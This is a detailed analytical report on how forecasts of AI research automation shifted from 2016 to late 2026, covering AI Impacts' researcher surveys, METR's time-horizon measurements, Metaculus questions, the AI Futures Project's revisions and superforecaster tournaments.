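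The FAOL curve is flat because respondents disagree. When Adamczewski plotted their probabilities for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The average of two such groups depends mostly on how many people are in each. If a tenth of respondents had moved from the low group to the high one, the combined probability would have risen by nearly ten percentage points, enough to shift the forecast date by decades even if no one else had changed their answer.

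Neither explanation accounts for the forecast for truck drivers. Respondents in 2023 put the automation of that occupation about 12 years away. If they had cut every forecast by a third, the remaining time would have fallen by about six years, but the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than 2.4 years. Forecasts for assembling LEGO from instructions and beating professional testers at Atari games did not get shorter either, so researchers had not become uniformly more bullish.

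The hardest task in both surveys was routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to do this, and in the fixed-probabilities half this remaining time had not changed since 2022 (the interval runs from about seven years shorter to seven years longer). HLMI meanwhile came 12 or 13 years closer. Researchers in 2022 therefore seem to have expected a long gap between AI doing the hardest tasks on the list and automating everything else, but almost none a year later. On this reading, they changed their minds less about particular skills than about how much would remain to be done once AI had them.

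Compared with the 2016 survey, forecasts for the near-term tasks show even less sign of rising expectations. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks and found that 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Seven years had passed, so a later date can still mean a shorter wait. Researchers had been too optimistic about several specific tasks, but this did not lead them to push back their forecast for HLMI.

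### The unchanged view of explosive progress

Surveyed researchers expected research to be automated sooner in 2023 than in 2022, but their view of what would follow did not change. In each round, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

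| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

The median answer was "about even chance" in all three surveys. The full distributions also show no gradual drift, which a median over five broad bands could miss. The share who called the argument likely or quite likely was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. About 300 to 400 people answered in the later surveys, so differences of that size are within sampling error.

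Answers to two related questions were just as stable. In every round, respondents gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. The median chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI was 10% in every round. The 30-year figure rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

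Both questions are about what happens once HLMI exists, whenever that is. If the forecast date for HLMI moves 13 years closer and the chance of a speed-up after it stays the same, then the implied date of the speed-up also moves closer. Researchers may not have drawn that conclusion, because AI Impacts never asked them for a date. Their answers may also have stayed stable because many of them were new to the argument. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive, and "about even" is a natural answer for someone meeting an argument for the first time.

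### How much depends on wording and method

The 17-year gap between the two HLMI framings in 2023 is visible in the raw answers, before curve-fitting. Half the respondents were asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, and their median answer was 20 years. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and their median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The disagreement was worse for FAOL, where one half gave a median of 70 years for even odds and the other gave a median probability of 10% within 50 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

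Even the half with the later forecasts in 2023 put the median date for HLMI in late 2057, slightly earlier than the 2060 that both halves together had given in 2022. A fairer comparison is between people who saw the same framing in each round. For the fixed-probabilities half, the remaining time fell by 12.5 years. Grace and colleagues publish no equivalent test for the fixed-years half.

The 70-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts makes it hard to put a date on research automation. AI Impacts also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An answer of a quarter of the distance in five years, for example, implies 20 years in total. The median projection was 19 years, close to the HLMI forecast of 24 and far from the FAOL forecast of 93. The measure is crude, because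 it assumes steady progress and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before AI can do everything. Still, it gives some reason to take the earlier date more seriously.

Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis used only the 2023 answers, so it did not re-estimate the shift from 2022. He objected that the gamma curve fitted to each respondent's three answers has too few parameters to pass through three points. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

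Adamczewski's choice of average mattered far more. His pooled, median-based forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method's 20% and 80% dates, for HLMI alone, are 2031 and 2110. Adamczewski recommends quoting a range such as 2048 to 2103 instead of the 50% year, because the respondents disagreed so widely. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

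Readers have mostly seen the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that reported a forecast for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The widely repeated statement that AI researchers moved their forecast from 2060 to 2047 is accurate, but their forecast for full automation also moved, from the middle of the next century to the beginning of it.

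### Whether the respondents had changed

The response rate was 15%, and the people who did not reply could have held quite different views. One commenter on AI Impacts' post pointed out that leading medical journals expect at least 60%, and suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation. Another replied that the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, that a bias strong enough to overturn the results was implausible, and that non-response matters less for changes between surveys than for the forecasts in any single survey.

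A bias present in both survey rounds largely cancels out when they are compared, so only a change in who replied could create a false shift. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not respond in 2023. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. Citation counts had no significant relation to forecasts of HLMI, and the added venues did not shift the HLMI date much.

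The answers about risk are evidence against the worry that publicity about AI risk in 2023 drew in alarmed researchers, who might also expect AI to advance quickly. An influx of such respondents should have raised the estimates of risk. Instead, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. On two more direct questions about extinction, the medians stayed at 5% and 10%.

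ESPAI's published comparison still can't show how individual researchers changed their answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on an earlier, small panel of researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was too small to establish that this was a real change. Researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave 2060 for a slightly looser definition of human-level machine intelligence. The date was therefore almost the same in new samples from 2016, 2019 and 2022, so chance is unlikely to explain the break in 2023.

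### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 can explain

The timing is strong circumstantial evidence that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed the HLMI forecast. Researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 already knew about GPT-3, and that spring's new language and image models were public before the survey opened. Yet their forecast was the same as six years earlier. The cause of the later change either occurred in the following 14 months or took researchers that long to absorb.

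The events that Grace and colleagues list between the two surveys include the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, as well as open letters on AI risk and new moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. AI Impacts did not ask respondents why they held their views, so no one can check whether heavy users of ChatGPT, for example, revised theirs more than others did.

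In the fixed-probabilities half, the forecast time remaining fell by a statistically significant amount for seven of the 32 tasks, where chance alone would produce one or two such falls. Five of the seven tasks involved language. The largest falls were six years for writing a best-selling novel or story and five years for giving good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer. The other three language tasks were transcribing speech in noisy surroundings, translating speech with the help of subtitled films, and answering open-ended questions from the web. The remaining two tasks were a five-kilometre race for a two-legged robot and reconstructing a scene on video from a new angle.

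That pattern is roughly what one would expect if language models had changed researchers' minds. Such a change would also help explain why the forecast for AI researchers, whose work is largely reading, writing and programming, moved earlier while the forecast for truck drivers did not. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the intervals for individual tasks are wide, forecasts for some language tasks barely moved, and the robot race does not fit the pattern.

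In 2023, 60% of surveyed researchers said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, up slightly from 56% in 2022 but below 67% in 2016. If the new models had convinced researchers by speeding up progress in their own areas, this figure should have risen more. Perhaps progress in other areas impressed many of them.

AI Impacts held no survey round in the winter of 2022–23, during the three and a half months between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so its surveys can't separate the two models' effects on forecasts. Grace and colleagues' journal article on the series appeared in October 2025 but leaves out the 2024 round, so its latest forecasts come from researchers who had not yet seen a reasoning model or a capable coding agent.

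## Reasoning models and coding agents, late 2024 to 2026

When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in October 2023, the best-known AI systems were chatbots. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced a stronger one, o3, that December. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. Coding agents spread over the same period. An agent combines a model with software that gives it tools such as a command line, so the model can run its code, read any error messages and try again.

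*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sorted models' failed attempts at software tasks by cause. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The most common cause of o1's failures was giving up too early, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

Forecasters now had a measure of how long a job an AI system could finish by itself. METR calls this the time horizon, and it became the main input to forecasts of automated coding. It is still a proxy for research automation, because most of the tasks used to measure it are software engineering and few resemble research.

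### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the rest were software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. Only seven were machine-learning research engineering tasks, each set at eight hours.

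METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or a researcher's estimate where there were none. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For an agent with time horizon *h* and a task of length *t*, the fitted probability of success is

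p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives t = h/4^(1/β). In METR's data, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

o3's 50% horizon was 110 minutes. With that β, o3 would succeed at 63% of one-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 22 minutes or less.

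GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of horizon against release date gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. o3's horizon was significantly above this line. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also have a much higher or lower than 50% chance of success on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never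 solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. An hour-long task by METR's measure might therefore take an experienced insider 3 to 12 minutes. Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, which lack clear feedback, although they improved on those at a similar rate to other tasks.

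### From task length to a date for automated coding

The time horizon suited forecasters because it covered six years of models on one scale, while most benchmarks became too easy within a year or two. The scale is also in units of human work, so a forecaster can ask what length of task would be enough to replace an engineer. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project related the horizon to effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), chose a horizon that would correspond to the Automated Coder, and projected when AI developers would reach it.

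Such a projection depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days would put the 167-hour horizon in December 2028. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, put that year's doubling time at around 135 days, which would move the date to September 2027.

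Errors in the measured horizons matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months.

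In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a different problem by refitting the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so part of the growth after GPT-4 was easier than it looked. They do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.

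Forecasters also have to guess how long a time horizon an AI needs to qualify as an Automated Coder. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone. Its members also disagreed about how much faster each doubling of the horizon would be than the last, an assumption that can change the forecast enormously.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, suggests that the required horizon might be fairly short because a month-long software project can usually be split into pieces, unlike a one-hour debugging job. If all large projects could be split this way, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long task.

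By then METR was running out of hard tasks. In February 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval spans about 16 months of growth at the 2025 rate. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on a wider set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

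### Metaculus after GPT-4

The forecast date on Metaculus's strong AGI question changed little over this period. It was October 2031 in spring 2023 and reportedly July 2031 at the start of 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI announced o3. By February 2026 it was 2033, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

| Date of reading | Strong question | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | about 8½ years |
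| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | about 6½ years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | about 7 years |

The remaining time fell by two years between the first two readings, almost entirely because time had passed. During 2025, when coding agents became widely useful, the forecast date moved at least a year and a half later.

Sarma and colleagues write that, as of 2025, the forecasts on the two Metaculus questions had shifted from 50 years away to five years away. They are right about the overall direction, but nearly all of the movement came before the first reasoning model.

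The strong question's robotics test may explain some of this, since a forecaster could be very impressed by coding agents and still predict the same date. Forecasters may also have already expected this much progress. But we can't tell from three readings how the forecast changed between them, and the last reading is from nine months before METR published the report that led several other forecasters to change their forecasts.

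### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published the fullest record of revisions to forecasts of research automation itself. A handful of people make its forecasts, using a shared model and then adjusting the output by judgment.

| Published | Forecast | What mainly changed it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) | A new model |
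| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: slightly earlier than in April | New methods and some new evidence |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably during 2027 | New evidence |

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year. Many readers had taken it for the median, which is later when a forecast has an early peak and a long tail. Eli Lifland recalls in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

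Lifland's own median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, but he added time for errors in the model that nobody had yet found.

In December 2025, the group's new model gave timelines three to five years longer. The group attributed most of this change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. It also lowered its estimate of how large that speed-up already was at the start of the scenario. The timelines therefore lengthened mostly because the modelling changed, not because an AI system had disappointed.

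Some people had found 2025 disappointing, however. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. He estimated that progress was instead about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

In April 2026, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder moved earlier by about as much as Kokotajlo's, partly because of faster growth in the time horizon. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's update observed that the forecasters' dates now lay between those of April and December 2025, so the new evidence had reversed only part of the 2025 shift to later dates.

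The same evidence had surprised Cotra. On 14 January she forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. On 5 March, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, she raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and gave more weight to two other results. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and agents had written a working browser and a C compiler.

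In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the time horizon, previously central to the model, one of three inputs. The second was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. The third was the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown faster than most entrants expected in the survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

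The group gave uplift the most weight. In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 delays that date by less than four months, and shortening the doubling time to three and a half months moves it up to about November 2027.

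The weak point is the data on uplift. In surveys of Anthropic employees, the typical estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, this means that uplift minus one doubled every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model used for the later survey, was above Anthropic's long-term trend in capability. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much the models help them, but that would greatly distort the doubling time only if the bias had been growing.

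The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the parameters and the same model turned them into dates, though the group tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

Another input was how fast actual progress was compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By the summer, their estimate was about 75%, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. In response, Kokotajlo moved his date only one month earlier.

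### The November revision and METR's report on Anthropic

On 10 November the group published a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This milestone is much closer to full research automation than the Automated Coder is. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now expected this harder milestone to arrive earlier than the date Kokotajlo had given in April for automated coding.

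The main reason was a report that METR had published five days earlier, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for 11 weeks. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into one index, which had been rising by about 15 points a year and rose by about 29 points a year from October 2025. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

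METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The acceleration adds 0.9 times the old rate of progress, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4%.

Both numbers in this calculation are uncertain. If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of 1.45. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3, in which case an 80% share would give AI a factor of 1.24. Outsiders cannot properly check the attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

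The 2027 forecast doesn't depend entirely on the 80% guess. One of the group's methods extrapolates research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. This method gave a date before the end of 2027 even if progress only continued at its recent rate. Other simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the group kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median date was February 2027. The group thought the matter urgent, so it published before working out why its earlier model had been wrong.

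The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but within weeks he thought people were revising their forecasts too fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured the acceleration of AI research, not whether automated researchers could quickly master every other field. This objection applies more to forecasts of superintelligence than to forecasts of research automation. He also makes an argument that applies to both. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but he thinks that more computing power for experiments probably contributed. If so, AI caused less of the acceleration than it appears.

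In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam challenges the link between test scores and real research. Naam compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Task lengths on the path in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times those observed.

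Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had earlier estimated that the same gap was far smaller, with horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam's projections lie beyond the range that METR can measure reliably, so some of his gap may come from the extrapolation. But in both comparisons, agents do worse on real internal work than on the tests.

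### Patel, Erdil and the evidence from mathematics

Three days after the AI Futures Project's revision, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

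A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had expected AI to take longer to prove theorems publishable in top journals than to achieve any other task on the list, so the fast progress was a surprise. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof, while an AI experiment may be expensive and give an ambiguous answer. Redwood Research estimated that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check were about 20 times longer than on METR's suite.

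Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for slower timelines, still expects full automation to take longer. His median was 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in late November 2026. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation covers far more than AI research, so his median is not a forecast for research automation and is compatible with taking an early date for it seriously.

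Patel and Erdil are individuals, not a sample of any group. Patel's revision shows that the evidence from 2026 could change the mind of a well-informed sceptic of short timelines, but it doesn't show how many other people that evidence persuaded.

### Whether the dates moved when the triggers appeared

In 2026, forecasters revised their forecasts soon after the events they cited. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, Cotra raised her forecast two weeks later, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates on 2 April. In November the sequence took less than a week. METR's report appeared on the 5th, and the next day Cotra calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project followed on the 10th.

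These forecasters also gave their reasons, so the case that the evidence caused their revisions is stronger than for the 2023 survey of researchers.

The reasoning models of late 2024 produced no comparable change in forecasts. The date on Metaculus's strong question was almost the same shortly after o3 was announced as in spring 2023, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates later in its next major revision. Forecasters may have needed to see what agents built on these models could do, which METR's measurements showed only gradually.

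Evidence could also reach forecasters long after the change it measured. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, but for about a year the most relevant data stayed inside the company. The AI Futures Project published its longer forecast in December 2025 and learned of METR's estimate only in November 2026.

The November revisions should not count as separate confirmations, because they drew on a single report about one company and the forecasters were in close contact. Cotra works at METR, though she took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of her post four days before they published their own forecast.

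## Superforecasters and expert panels, 2022 to 2026

The forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 were a small group, and several knew one another. Two Forecasting Research Institute projects cover larger and more varied groups. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from superforecasters and experts in the months before ChatGPT's release, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed similar groups since mid-2025. Superforecasters gave 2060 for advanced AI in the XPT and 2047 for AGI in LEAP. These were different questions, so the 13-year difference does not show how far their forecasts moved.

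Superforecasters first stood out in a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Sarma and colleagues credit the tournament with showing that systematically tracking accuracy can identify people who forecast substantially better than a baseline. They consider it an open problem to extend such methods to questions about the distant future. Superforecasters who give a date for AGI have proven their skill on a different kind of question.

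### What superforecasters believed just before ChatGPT

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among them. A 2023 post by Hadshar reverses these numbers, probably by mistake. The discrepancy makes little difference to the AI forecasts, because only about 30 superforecasters answered each AGI question.

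*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. The last stage was another round of deliberation.

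The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Questions about later decades would take too long to resolve, so for those it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

Two of the XPT questions were about general AI. One asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests. Three were versions of the non-robotics tests in Metaculus's strong AGI question, and the fourth was the weak question's test on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The other question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

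| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

People often quote the XPT superforecasters as giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. That figure fits their forecasts on the advanced AI question, which were 5% by 2035 and 50% by 2060.

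Advanced AI is an easier milestone than Metaculus's strong AGI because it requires no robotics. Yet on 31 October 2022, the day the XPT closed, Metaculus's median for strong AGI was 2040, 20 years before the superforecasters' date for advanced AI. The superforecasters knew about that year's progress. In their written explanations, their teams mentioned impressive language models, faster progress than predicted, and other forecasts that had recently moved earlier. Some participants replied that this gave the recent past too much weight, or that the gains from making models larger might slow.

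Like the Metaculus questions, both XPT questions are only proxies for research automation. The experts' dates are also weak evidence of views across the AI field, because only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the Bostrom question.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views, even though both groups had incentives to share their best arguments.

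The superforecasters' dates for advanced AI moved closer together during the tournament, with their standard deviation falling by 38%, while the AI experts' standard deviation rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the AI experts' standard deviation roughly tripled, though in a group of five, one person's change of mind could have caused the increase.

### The same superforecasters, asked differently

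Between November 2022 and February 2023, many XPT participants filled in a follow-up survey, this time without prizes or discussion. It let them forecast AGI more directly, using almost the same definition as Samotsvety had in September 2022. AGI meant AI that could cheaply replace human labor or change the world as much as that would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%.

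Samotsvety, whose members also had strong forecasting records, had put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%, so a good record does not by itself lead forecasters to expect AGI late. Who joins a group and which arguments its members find persuasive seem to matter at least as much.

The follow-up answers are also hard to reconcile with the tournament. Superforecasters who took part in both had put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI at 21% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. A 13% chance by 2070 is lower than either, although the year falls between them. The definitions differ, but some answers within the follow-up survey conflict as well:

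- About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, which meant by 2072.
- The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them contradicted themselves.

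ChatGPT came out during this survey, but the answers can't show how superforecasters reacted to it. The changed wording had made AGI look further away than in the tournament, which would have hidden any modest shift toward expecting AGI sooner.

### What would change forecasters' minds about faster research

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on the consequences of automating AI research. The participants were eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. Unlike the XPT, the pilot addressed research automation directly, but it focused on how automation would affect the pace of progress rather than when it would happen.

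The pilot measured progress in effective compute, which combines larger training runs and better algorithms in one number. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, its effective compute is four times that of the old model. Developers using the old algorithms would have needed four times the old model's computing power to match the new one, if they had about three months to adapt to the larger scale.

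Forecasters gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If that factor is G, the average yearly growth factor was G^(1/6) in the earlier period and would have to be at least G^(1/2) in the later one. Since

G^(1/2) = (G^(1/6))³,

a threefold acceleration means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. A year's worth of the old progress would then take four months.

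The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. They thought progress was most likely to accelerate in improvements made after a model's initial training, such as the methods behind reasoning models.

METR then asked how these probabilities would change if AI systems reached certain research abilities. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18% and the experts' would barely move, to 20.5%. The gap would shrink from 12 points to 2.5. The groups seem to have disagreed more about whether AI would have this ability in time than about what it would lead to.

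A simple calculation supports this reading. The overall probability of acceleration must be at least the chance of reaching the research milestone multiplied by the chance of acceleration once it is reached. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' median views could therefore put the chance of reaching the milestone at no more than 8/18, or about 44%. Individual forecasters' views differ, so this is only a rough guide to what the group believed.

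A very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research engineering tasks, would have changed participants' forecasts little, because many already expected AI to beat top human scores on it by 2027. One participant also doubted that success on the benchmark would show much about novel, open-ended research. METR took the contrast with the month-long projects as partial support for the idea that the length of research tasks AI can do helps predict research automation, though those projects were also more open-ended than RE-Bench.

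More evidence would not remove every disagreement. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts would think a threefold acceleration in progress more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful. The groups also disagreed about whether acceleration would lead to extreme social effects, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year. Experts usually assumed that such an acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split.

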